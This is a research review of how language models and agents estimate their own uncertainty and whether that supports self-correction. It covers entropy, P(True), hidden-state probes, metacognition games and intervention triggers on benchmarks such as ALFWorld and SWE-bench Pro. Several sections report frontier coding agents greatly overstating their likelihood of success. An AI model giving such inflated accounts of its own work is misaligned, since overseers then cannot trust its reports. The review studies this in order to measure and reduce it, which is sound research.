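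Comparing several answers to the same question avoids both problems. Suppose a model answers "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" ten times. It writes "George Eliot" four times, "Mary Ann Evans" (Eliot's real name) three times, "It was George Eliot" once and "Jane Austen" twice. If every wording counts as a separate answer, the entropy is 1.85 bits, close to the maximum of 2 bits for four distinct answers. Semantic entropy first groups the answers that mean the same thing, usually with a separate model that judges whether one sentence implies another. That leaves groups of eight and two, and the entropy falls to 0.72 bits. A simpler measure of agreement is the share of answers in the largest group, here 80%.

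Sampling can't reveal an error that the model makes every time, because ten answers of "Jane Austen" would have an entropy of zero even if that answer were wrong. It also takes a lot of computation for an agent, which would have to draw extra samples at every step. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that actions are also harder to group than sentences. Two different database queries may return the same result, and the same query may return different results after the database has changed.

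P(True) avoids the extra samples because it requires only one short question about a finished answer. Verbalized confidence works with any model, but the stated percentage is generated text, and models tend to give high, round numbers.

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the model's hidden state, a list of typically thousands of numbers that the model computes at each token. Researchers collect hidden states for answers they have already marked right or wrong, then train the probe to separate the two groups. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

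| Signal | Access it needs | Cost beyond one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short extra call |
| Agreement among k samples | Text only | k − 1 more answers |
| Semantic entropy | Text only | k − 1 more answers, plus comparisons between them |
| Probe | Hidden states, and marked answers for training | Almost none once trained |
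| Verbalized confidence | Text only | About one line of text |

### What the 2022 experiments measured

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested early pretrained Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the largest models gave to the options closely matched how often those options were correct. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got worse. The models were better at comparing concrete options than at judging whether any of them was right.

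The researchers then used P(True) to have the models judge their own answers to trivia, arithmetic, word problems and programming tasks. The 52-billion-parameter model's answers were right far more often when it gave them a P(True) above 50% than they were overall. But without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50%. Adding twenty examples improved calibration more than it improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model five of its sampled answers before asking about one of them helped more with short answers than with code and word problems. Models of every size were also better at judging answers written by smaller models. This fits Song and colleagues' later finding that better models' errors are harder to catch.

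In a separate experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share that were correct as the training target. The table gives the 52-billion-parameter model's AUROC, first after training on trivia alone and then after training on the first four tasks.

| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
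|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The model learned to predict its success well on the kinds of question it had trained on, but this ability transferred unevenly to new kinds. When trained only on trivia, it gave uniformly low probabilities of success on passage completion, so it was very poorly calibrated on that task.

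A model's predictions of its own success might depend more on how hard a question is for any model than on what that model knows. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of roughly equal ability pretrained on different data. Each model predicted its own success slightly better than it predicted the other's.

### Telling hard questions from wrong answers

A signal can have a high AUROC even if it can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Suppose a model gets 90% of the easy half of a test right and 30% of the hard half. A signal that only distinguishes easy questions from hard ones would have an AUROC of 0.81. It would give every attempt at the same question the same score, so it could show where extra effort might help but not which version of an answer to keep.

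*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) separates these two abilities in models that run each token through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions that already took the question's difficulty into account. They could still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, which difficulty can't explain.

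This problem most affects probes that read the hidden state before the model has written anything. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that prompt length alone predicted better than chance whether the model's first attempt at a programming task would pass. The hidden state still carried a signal after the analysis controlled for length, but that signal could reflect other features that make a task hard. Such a probe also gives the same prediction for every attempt that begins from the same prompt.

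How well a probe works also depends on its design. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that a linear probe predicted the success of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with an AUROC of 0.64 when the model reasoned at high effort. A small neural network using the same hidden states reached 0.76. A weak result from a linear probe therefore doesn't show that the hidden states lack the information.

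Researchers disagree about whether hidden states give a model special knowledge of its own errors. *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) notes that internal signals often separate right answers from wrong ones better than the model's statements do, but that where in the model these signals lie is unsettled. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites contrary evidence. One study it cites found that predictors trained on the past answers of several models did about as well as probes built for one model. Another found that when a model recalled a false fact, its internal state looked the same as when it recalled a true one.

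### Intermediate answers in reasoning models

Reasoning models often reach an answer, write "wait" and try another approach, so a single solution can contain several answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether a probe could identify which of these intermediate answers were correct. They used five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and QwQ-32B. A program split each chain of reasoning into passages at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check", and Gemini 2.0 Flash compared each intermediate answer with the answer key. The probe's input was the model's hidden state at the end of each passage.

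With the 8-billion-parameter Llama version, the AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on logic puzzles. Probes for larger models generally did better. A probe trained on GSM8K worked nearly as well on MATH but scored only 0.56 on the logic puzzles. Good ranking can also transfer to a new task without good calibration. A probe trained on logic puzzles ranked answers to AIME competition problems well, with an AUROC of 0.81, but its probabilities were off by 31 percentage points on average.

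The probe could partly predict whether an intermediate answer would be correct before the model had written it. On MATH, the probe's accuracy peaked at 79% and was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through a passage. Accuracy is a poor measure here because about 77% of the intermediate answers were right, so approving all of them would have scored almost as well. The probe's AUROC of 0.84 is better evidence that it could tell right answers from wrong ones.

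A probe worked much worse on the non-reasoning Llama 3.1 8B, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens the signal. The comparison may overstate the effect. The non-reasoning model gives one answer per problem, so its probe had at most 1,000 training examples, while the reasoning model's probe had more than 6,000.

The researchers then used the probe to decide when the model should stop reasoning. On MATH, stopping once the probe gave an answer a 90% chance of being right used 19% fewer tokens and left accuracy unchanged at 88.6%. A threshold of 85% used 24% fewer tokens, with accuracy at 88.2%. The model had been continuing after its hidden state already indicated a right answer, so it wasn't making full use of that information. But early stopping didn't raise accuracy at these thresholds, so the result gives no evidence that the model could have corrected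 more of its errors.

### Whether the model can use what a probe reads

A probe is a separate program trained with an answer key. The information it reads from a hidden state may not affect anything the model later writes. An internal signal can also drive a model's behavior without being accurate, as with the "buggy code" direction in Qwen2.5 7B. To show that a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behavior changes, or give the model a task it can do well only by using the signal.

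Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, took the first approach. They gave 7,227 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B, showed it each of its answers, asked whether the answer was correct, and then asked for a second answer. Gemma rejected 32% of its wrong answers and only 2% of its right ones, and its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

Those rates explain why revision helped. Out of 100 answers, about 24.5 were wrong. Gemma rejected about 7.8 of the wrong answers and 1.5 of the 75.5 right ones. About 84% of the answers it rejected were wrong, so changing them put few right answers at risk. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected but only 27% of the wrong answers it had accepted.

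The researchers looked for the source of these verdicts in the hidden state at the line break right after the answer. The model computes this state before it sees the request to check its work. Among wrong answers, a probe of this state predicted whether Gemma would accept or reject the answer with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 for a combination of stated confidence and token probabilities. Gemma's stated confidence predicted a different outcome, whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.74. When the researchers corrupted the information about the answer elsewhere in the model, restoring the activations at the line break brought back Gemma's ability to detect errors. This is evidence that the model uses this state to detect errors, at least on short factual questions.

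There is weaker evidence that Gemma also represents whether it can fix an error. Among the wrong answers it changed, the probe predicted which changes would succeed with an AUROC of 0.61, while stated confidence and token probabilities did no better than chance. A model may therefore recognize an error but have little indication of whether its second answer will be right. Gemma also accepted 68% of its wrong answers, despite having a usable signal of its errors.

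### Tests that reward a model for knowing its limits

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, presented at ICLR in 2026, Ackerman (2025) took the second approach, using games that a model plays better if it knows when it is likely to be wrong. The study adapts experiments in which animals can decline a test when they are unsure. Ackerman tested 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025, including GPT-5 without extended thinking and Claude Opus 4.1.

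In the Delegate Game, a model sees how a simulated teammate performed on earlier questions. For each new question, it chooses whether to answer or let the teammate answer, aiming to maximize the team's score. A model could do fairly well by delegating any question that looks hard, so Ackerman controlled for topic, question length, human difficulty ratings and, where possible, the model's estimate of how many people would know the answer. The remaining correlation between a model's choices and its earlier accuracy was at most 0.3. The correlation with the entropy of its earlier answers reached nearly 0.5.

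These correlations show that models make some use of an internal signal, and newer models generally used it more. Its practical value was small, since only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever raised the team's accuracy above what either the model or the teammate achieved alone, by 5.4 points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. Models also relied on misleading cues in the questions. Several delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions. Some models, including GPT-5, tended not to delegate, which may reflect their training more than a lack of self-knowledge.

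The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can work out what it would have answered. Ackerman told the model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing that answer, and asked for a different one. In a control condition, he told the model that its answer had been lost and asked it to choose again. With the control condition's rate of changed answers subtracted, models changed their answers at most about half as often as perfect self-knowledge would allow. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini were the only models whose results on both sets of questions Ackerman couldn't explain by simpler strategies, such as choosing an implausible option.

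### Coding agents that forecast their own success

An agent's success depends on a long series of edits and commands, so judging its chances may be harder than judging a single answer. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested such judgments on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines across four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all frontier models at the time, attempted the tasks. A second agent running the same model estimated the chance that the attempt would succeed or had succeeded. It could read the project's files but not run code or tests.

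The second agent gave its estimate before the work began, during the work, or after seeing the finished patch. In another version, it was told to look for bugs in the patch before giving an estimate. The table shows the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where Kaddour and colleagues discuss them.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
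| Average prediction after finishing | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before starting | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after finishing | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

All three models greatly overestimated their success. The evidence on whether they could tell good patches from bad ones is less precise, because Gemini, for example, succeeded on only 22 tasks. In the table, only the interval for Claude after looking for bugs lies entirely above 0.5. The data are compatible with no ability to tell the patches apart, but for GPT and Claude also with a moderately useful signal.

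For all three models, the estimate made before starting had a higher AUROC than the ordinary review of the finished patch, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. On a task involving a browser's dark mode, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because it might not find the exact name of a setting. After seeing a coherent patch, it estimated 82%, but the patch failed. Gemini's early estimates were still of little use because they averaged 99%.

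These AUROCs are far below the 0.89 to 0.99 that Khullar and colleagues found when GPT-5 rated its own patches. The models and tasks differ, but the gap shows that an AUROC measured on one set of tasks may not hold on another.

#### Doubt during the work

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each attempt. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, then rose to 61% at the review of the finished patch. GPT's fell from 67% at the first point to 47% at the third. Average confidence in successful and failed attempts stayed within about five percentage points throughout, and Claude's fell slightly more in the successful ones. Stopping attempts whenever confidence dropped would therefore have been about as likely to end a successful attempt as a failing one.

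Kaddour and colleagues call this doubt uninformative. That description fits GPT and Claude better than Gemini, whose AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first point to 0.64 at the other two. With 100 tasks, though, the rise could easily be due to chance.

#### Asking for bugs

Instructions to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. The agent may have found real faults in bad patches, or the instructions may have made it more pessimistic about every patch. Kaddour and colleagues distinguished these explanations by comparing how far the estimates fell for working and failing patches.

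| Model | Fall for working patches | Fall for failing patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

GPT lowered its estimates almost uniformly, so searching for bugs improved its calibration but didn't help it tell passing patches from failing ones. Gemini and Claude lowered theirs more for failing patches, which suggests that they noticed some real faults, though neither model's difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line fix that added a field to a search. The bug-finding reviewer saw that another function would still leave the field out of the results and gave the patch 25%, and it did fail. Searching for bugs roughly doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

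Favoring their own work doesn't explain the models' overconfidence. In a smaller test of 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

When an agent fails this often, its poor discrimination matters less for deciding when to revise than for deciding when to stop. At GPT's success rate of 35%, the break-even multiplier is 0.35 / 0.65, so revising every patch raises the overall success rate as long as the recovery rate is more than about 0.54 times the harm rate. But a developer who accepted every patch that the agent estimated was more than 50% likely to work would accept many that don't.

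### What changes over many steps

An agent can be well calibrated about each step and still misjudge the whole task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* shows this with two steps that depend on the same coin toss. An agent that gives each step a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated on each, and multiplying the two estimates gives a 25% chance of success. But the true chance is 50% if both steps succeed on heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other tails.

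Multiplying confidence estimates across steps also magnifies small errors in them. Suppose an agent states 95% confidence at each of 20 independent steps but has only a 90% chance of succeeding at each. The product of its estimates is 36%, while its true chance of completing every step is 12%. Real agents can sometimes repair a bad step, which complicates the calculation further.

The paper also measured agents' forecasts as they worked. At every step, the agent stated its confidence in the current action and its estimated chance of completing the whole task. Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 HotpotQA questions by searching for articles, with at most six steps per question. Its forecast was 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Averaging over all the steps hides much of this drift because the early and late errors partly cancel.

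The same drift appeared in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has up to 50 steps to complete a chore. Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts averaged 12 points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. Its confidence in individual actions was too low throughout, so an agent can be overconfident about a task and underconfident about its steps at the same time.

The agent is overconfident late in an attempt partly because successful attempts end early. The attempts still running at step 45 are mostly failures, and the agent doesn't lower its forecast enough. A formula using only the step number separated successful from failed ALFWorld attempts with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.53 for Qwen's own forecasts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the formula scored 0.77 and the forecasts only 0.29, so the model usually gave higher forecasts to attempts that failed than to those that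 succeeded.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts ranked its attempts better than the step number did when the researchers tested it on the HotpotQA questions in August 2026. The model took only 2.7 steps on average, so the step number carried no useful information. Gemini answered 72% of the questions correctly, compared with 66% for Qwen2.5-32B, but its calibration was worse. Averaged over all steps, the gap between its forecasts and its actual success was 25 points, twice Qwen's. Gemini 3.1 Pro is newer than the three models in Kaddour and colleagues' study, though the HotpotQA tasks were much shorter.

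The ALFWorld results also suggest that an agent's doubt has to come early to be useful. The first step that moved Qwen3.5-9B further from its goal came about a third of the way through an attempt, and its stated confidence in that step averaged 86%. In attempts with such a step, it later undid the damage about 60% of the time but completed the chore only 10% of the time, compared with about 78% in attempts without one. Harder chores probably account for some of that difference. The paper attributes the rest to the agent using up its remaining steps on the repair.

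### What recalibration can repair

If a model assigns 90% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time, a developer can replace 90% with 60%. Recalibration does this systematically by fitting a rule that converts stated probabilities into observed success rates. Kadavath and colleagues found that a version of their model trained with human feedback looked badly calibrated, but one adjustment that spread its probabilities more evenly over the options mostly fixed this on three tests.

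The usual recalibration methods keep answers in the same order of confidence, so they can't make confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For the Qwen2.5-32B agent on HotpotQA, recalibration reduced the average calibration error from 12.5 points to 2.8, while the AUROC stayed at 0.59. The improvement in calibration was also partly misleading. Because recalibration applied the same rule at every step, it reduced the underconfidence at early steps but left the overconfidence at late steps almost unchanged.

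Llama 3.1 8B on ALFWorld is an extreme case. Recalibration cut its error from 65 points to less than 0.1, but only by replacing nearly every forecast with the average success rate, about 11%. The average is low because failing attempts last longer and so contribute more forecasts. The model's AUROC rose from 0.29 to 0.50 only because almost all the forecasts were tied. Reversing the original ranking would have given an AUROC of 0.71, but a developer would have to know in advance that higher forecasts from this model meant a lower chance of success, and the step number was a better predictor anyway.

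For GPT-5.2-Codex, recalibrating the ordinary review's estimates reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, far below the 0.30 that the more expensive search for bugs achieved. But the corrected estimates had an AUROC of 0.58, so a developer could use them to predict roughly how many patches would work but could learn little about which ones. Self-correction needs a trigger that picks out answers that are wrong often enough to be worth revising. Recalibration can show whether a group of doubtful answers meets that standard, but it can't create such a group if the model is about equally doubtful of its right and wrong answers.

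## Trials in which uncertainty decides when to correct

The simplest way to act on a model's uncertainty is a threshold trigger. A program computes an uncertainty score for an answer, or for each step of an agent's work. If the score passes a chosen value, the program has the model revise, try again or get help. Otherwise it leaves the work alone. A good trigger flags many failures and few successes, but even one that does this fairly well can lower accuracy.

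Suppose an agent succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks, and its doubt score has an AUROC of about 0.8. The trigger flags 28 of the 40 failures and 15 of the 60 successes. Revision can fix half of the failures within the agent's ability and none of the others. It also turns a third of the successes into failures.

| First attempt | Number | Flagged | Effect of revising the flagged attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
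| Right | 60 | 15 | 5 become wrong |
| Wrong but repairable | 12 | 8 | 4 become right |
| Wrong and beyond repair | 28 | 20 | None |

Accuracy fell from 60% to 59%, even though nearly two thirds of the flagged attempts were failures. The trigger still did much better than revising everything, which would have lost 20 successes and fixed 6 failures. A perfect failure detector would have raised accuracy to 66%. A signal that flagged only the 12 repairable failures would have done the same, although it would look like a poor failure detector because it would miss the other 28. The decision to revise should depend on whether revision would change the outcome, which an AUROC for failure doesn't measure.

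### Alarms that predict failure without preventing it

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured such losses in working agents in *The Intervention Paradox*. They trained a small critic model to predict from an unfinished trajectory whether the agent would fail. On new tasks its AUROC was 0.94, far better than most measures of an agent's own doubt. Whenever the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the program either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to its input. On 100 HotpotQA questions, MiniMax-M2.1's score fell from 64.0% to between 34.7% and 38.5%, depending on the version. Qwen3 8B started at 57.0% and lost between 2 and 7 points.

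Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. Qwen scored below 57% at all six thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9. It scored 51% with the critic at its usual threshold and 49% when interrupted just as often at random steps, so most of the damage seems to come from the interruption itself. All the losses on HotpotQA followed interventions in the first two steps, on questions that the agent would have answered correctly straight away. Undoing its first action often made it abandon a right answer and start an unnecessary search.

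Vasudev and colleagues also calculated that Qwen would have reached 64.7% if a perfect critic had limited the program's interventions to attempts that were going to fail. Always choosing the better of two complete attempts would have given 68.0%. The interventions did help a little on ALFWorld, the simulated household, by at most 2.8 points. The agents failed there more than 80% of the time, so they had few successes to lose.

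A high risk of failure can also call for different responses. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed ALFWorld attempts up to a chosen point, then separately tried letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert program, and quitting to save resources. Among states with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. These two kinds of state were mixed along the risk scale, so no threshold could separate them. Recalibrating the agent's confidence cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions.

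The researchers then kept the inputs and the prediction method the same but trained the monitor on how well handing over had worked, instead of on whether the agent had failed. This reduced the average shortfall relative to the best available option from 0.513 to 0.094, on a scale where a success is worth about 1 and a failure about −1. In a live trial on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the helper, a controller trained on such outcomes handed over 35% of the tasks and 45% succeeded. A trigger based on failure risk handed over 48%, and 37% succeeded.

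These gains depend on having GPT-5.4 take over from agents with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they are evidence more about delegation than about self-correction. In a small pilot, Zhang, Wan and colleagues also had the agent's own model repair its work from eight different states. Repair did better than continuing without it in at most one of the eight.

### Rewriting code when a probe signals doubt

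In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) tested a method that uses a model's hidden states to decide when it should try again. Three small code models wrote Python programs, and a probe used the hidden state near the end of each program to estimate semantic entropy, or how much repeated attempts would differ in behavior. If the estimate was above a threshold, the model wrote a new program. In a second version, the model kept trying until a program passed the benchmark's tests. Both versions allowed up to five attempts.

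| Model and benchmark | First attempt | Retries triggered by the probe | Retries until tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HumanEval | 39% | 29% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, HumanEval | 81% | 77% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, HumanEval | 61% | 58% | 87% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, BigCodeBench | 27.1% | 23.9% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, BigCodeBench | 29.7% | 25.8% | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, BigCodeBench | 18.1% | 23.9% | 38.1% |

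Retries triggered by the probe lowered accuracy by 3 to 10 points in five of the six settings. The exception was the setting with the lowest initial accuracy, where the model had the fewest correct programs to lose. However, the HumanEval results come from only 31 problems, and two of the three losses there were one problem each. The BigCodeBench results are more informative because they come from 155 tasks, but the changes were still only five to nine tasks.

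The probe may not account for all of the losses. The model wrote its first program by always choosing the most probable next token, but it sampled the replacements randomly, which often produces worse code. It also never had to find a fault in its first program. Separating the effect of the probe from the effect of sampling would have required the model to rewrite the same number of programs chosen at random.

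Retrying until the tests passed raised scores by 6 to 26 points, but this is not evidence of self-correction either. The tests are the benchmark's own grading tests, so they act as an oracle, and the last column of the table measures coverage, the share of problems that at least one of five attempts solves.

The same problem affects the study's comparison of uncertainty signals, in which "P(True)" had by far the strongest correlation with success for two of the three models. In other studies, P(True) is the model's own judgment of its answer. Rakasi and colleagues instead sampled several programs and calculated the share that passed the tests. That share predicts success because it directly estimates how often the model solves the problem. The correlation does not show that the model can detect its own errors, and a deployed agent without the tests could not compute the share.

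### Trying every step of a trajectory

In October 2026, Li, Duan and colleagues published a much larger experiment in *From Uncertainty to Action*. They intervened at every step before the last, rather than only where a trigger fired, and recorded what happened. They tested two recent open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 35B, on ALFWorld and two other benchmarks. In AppWorld, an agent writes code to operate simulated apps, such as email or payments, and in WebShop it buys a product from a simulated store.

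The agents first produced 1,864 ordinary trajectories. At each step, the researchers restored the agent's state, added one message to its input, and let it finish the task. They did this with four kinds of help:

- In reflection, the agent's own model assesses its progress toward the goal.
- A critic, which can inspect a copy of the environment, checks the work so far and proposes a corrected action.
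- A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writes the next action.
- In memory-based guidance, the agent's own model advises it with the help of a note on recurring mistakes, compiled from failed attempts at other tasks.

The resulting table contains about 82,000 alternative endings, each scored against the original attempt. It includes successful trajectories, so it records harm as well as recovery.

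On AppWorld, a classifier that combined 14 measures of uncertainty identified failed trajectories with an AUROC of up to 0.73. But the measures were little help in deciding where to intervene. For each failed trajectory, the researchers ranked the steps once by uncertainty and once by how much memory-based guidance had helped at that step. The best measure was P(True), the model's own judgment, but its median rank correlation was only 0.15 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation). Every measure got the order of the steps partly wrong for at least a quarter of the trajectories.

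P(True) was also among the worst measures for telling failed trajectories from successful ones. With Qwen, its AUROC on this task was 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. A signal chosen for its ability to detect failures can therefore be a bad guide to where help is useful.

Finding the mistake doesn't solve this problem. When another model judged the steps with hindsight, the first error in a recoverable trajectory tended to fall in the last third, while help was most useful around the middle. Intervening at steps judged wrong gained even less than intervening at steps judged right. This may be because an agent can go off course before it does anything clearly wrong, for example by not looking up a fact it will need later, but Li and colleagues don't test this explanation. Their result also complicates Tyen and colleagues' finding that models fix more errors when they know where the errors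 are. That experiment removed the faulty step and everything after it, whereas these interventions left the earlier work in place and added advice.

The best step at which to intervene also depended on the kind of help, so a step where a critic can help is often one where reflection can't. Across the four kinds of help, estimates of which trajectories were recoverable correlated moderately (0.17 to 0.66), but rankings of the steps within a trajectory had correlations of only 0.02 to 0.19.

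### Estimating the value of an intervention

Li and colleagues used the table to train a monitor called Value of Steering. For each step, it uses the 14 measures of uncertainty and the step number to predict how much the final score would change if the agent received memory-based guidance there. After an attempt ends, the monitor can compare all the steps and roll the agent back to the most promising one. It can also run during an attempt and intervene at the first step whose predicted value is high enough.

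A separate limit controls how often the monitor disturbs attempts that would have succeeded. If the training data contain 200 successful trajectories and the limit is 10%, the program finds the highest predicted value in each trajectory and sets the threshold so that only 20 of these values exceed it. Li and colleagues used limits between 5% and 30%, choosing whichever worked best in training. Calibrating the threshold this way doesn't guarantee the limit on new tasks, where the monitor may disturb a somewhat larger share.

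The limit matters because help can make performance much worse. On successful AppWorld trajectories, a message at a random step lowered Gemma's score by up to 14 points and Qwen's by up to 32, depending on the kind of help. Giving guidance once in every trajectory lowered Qwen's overall score by 9.9 points.

The monitor improved results in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and timing, by 7.8 points on average. Much of that average comes from Qwen on ALFWorld, which gained 25.9 points when the monitor was used after the attempt and 18.6 when it was used during it. The other ten combinations gained 4.9 points on average, and Qwen on AppWorld gained about 1. Training the same monitor to predict failure instead of the effect of help worked much less well. With Gemma on AppWorld, using this version after the attempt raised accuracy from 69.0% to 69.3%, while the version trained on measured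 outcomes raised it to 73.4%.

Part of the gain comes from giving the agent another chance. In a control condition, the researchers rewound the agent to the same step and let it continue without a message. Subtracting the effect of this rewind reduced Gemma's 10.7-point gain on ALFWorld to 5.0 and Qwen's 25.9-point gain to 17.3. It also eliminated Qwen's gain on AppWorld during the attempt.

#### Which gains count as self-correction

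The four kinds of help bring in different amounts of outside information or competence. For Gemma, Li and colleagues trained a separate monitor for each kind. The table shows the gains in percentage points, first for intervening after the attempt and then for intervening during it.

| Help | AppWorld | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reflection | 0.8, 1.0 | 8.0, 1.8 | 2.6, 0.2 |
| Critic with access to the environment | 2.2, 0.2 | 5.6, 2.7 | 5.1, 4.2 |
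| Next action from a stronger model | 1.9, 1.5 | 5.5, 3.1 | 4.6, 3.7 |
| Guidance with a note on past failures | 4.5, 4.6 | 10.7, 8.1 | 5.5, 5.8 |

Only the first row is close to intrinsic self-correction. Its average gain is 2.4 points, and more than half of the total comes from a single setting. Some of this gain probably comes from starting again rather than from reflection. On WebShop, a monitor that only rewound the agent gained 2.4 points when it did so after the attempt and 2.6 when it did so during the attempt. Reflection added almost nothing to the first result and did worse than rewinding alone in the second. On ALFWorld, rewinding alone after the attempt gained 4.6 points, compared with 8.0 for reflection.

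The critic's advantage is that it can look things up. If the agent treats a payment as sent, the critic can check the app to see whether the payment exists. The stronger model instead contributes its own competence for only one action, and then the original agent takes over again. *ReDAct* (2026) similarly passes an agent's uncertain actions to a larger model. A gain from such a system shows that the trigger can find good moments to delegate, but not that the smaller model can fix its own work.

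Memory-based guidance is harder to classify because the agent's own model writes the advice. But that advice is based on a note summarizing attempts that a benchmark had already marked as failures, so it uses information from outside the current attempt. This is closer to learning from graded practice than to rereading one's work. Because memory-based guidance was also the most effective kind of help in every column, most of the 7.8-point average gain cannot be credited to intrinsic self-correction.

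The method takes a lot of work to set up, because it needs the outcomes of interventions at every step for each benchmark, model and kind of help. The version that works after the attempt also needs an environment that can be reset. A simulated store is easy to reset, but an agent working in the real world can't undo some actions, such as sending an email that someone has already read.

### Reflecting when stated confidence is low

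*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, January 2026) presents Agentic UQ, a method that needs no training. The agent writes down its confidence in each action and the reason for any doubt, and keeps both in its memory. If the confidence is below a threshold, typically between 0.8 and 1, the agent holds back the action and proposes three alternatives that address the stated doubt. The program then picks an action that scores well on both agreement and confidence.

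For example, two of the three proposals might be to open the fridge, with confidences of 0.7 and 0.6, and the third might be to search the sink, with a confidence of 0.9. The program adds up the confidences for each action and divides each total by three. Opening the fridge scores 0.43 and searching the sink scores 0.30, so the agent opens the fridge. If the highest score is still below the threshold, the agent rereads its full history and repeats the process.

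In the original experiments, Agentic UQ raised the success rate from 63.6% to 74.3% on ALFWorld and from 29.3% to 42.9% on WebShop. A baseline that sampled several answers without using doubt as a trigger scored 69.5% and 37.1%, so sampling alone achieved more than half of each gain. Keeping the doubts in memory without using them to trigger reflection added about 2 points on each test.

Zhang, Choubey and colleagues report that the method corrected 14.3% of the baseline's failures and spoiled 3.6% of its successes. Those must be shares of all tasks, because their difference is exactly the 10.7-point gain on ALFWorld. The recovery rate is therefore about 39% and the harm rate about 6%, which puts the method well above the break-even point for an agent that succeeds on 63.6% of tasks. The researchers also noticed that trusting the agent's confidence after reflection is risky, because reflection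 often raised confidence more in failed attempts than in successful ones.

The confidence trigger did much worse in the later comparison by Li and colleagues. Combined with reflection, it gained 2.0 points on average across the 12 settings, but all of this came from the two settings with Qwen on ALFWorld. Those gains shrank to 0.3 points once the researchers subtracted the effect of rewinding. In the other ten, it lost 0.2 points on average.

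Li and colleagues rebuilt only the trigger from Agentic UQ, leaving out the memory of past doubts and the choice among three proposals. They also used smaller models than GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which appear in the original experiments. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against a bare threshold on stated confidence than against Agentic UQ as a whole. The correction method used after the trigger fires also matters. With the same trigger, Gemma scored 68.1% on AppWorld using reflection and 72.2% using memory-based guidance.

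One weakness of stated confidence is that it seldom varies. Gemma reported a confidence of exactly 1.0 at 86% of its AppWorld steps, and no threshold can separate those steps from one another. Stronger agents may have a similar problem, since Kaddour and colleagues found that frontier coding agents were overconfident.

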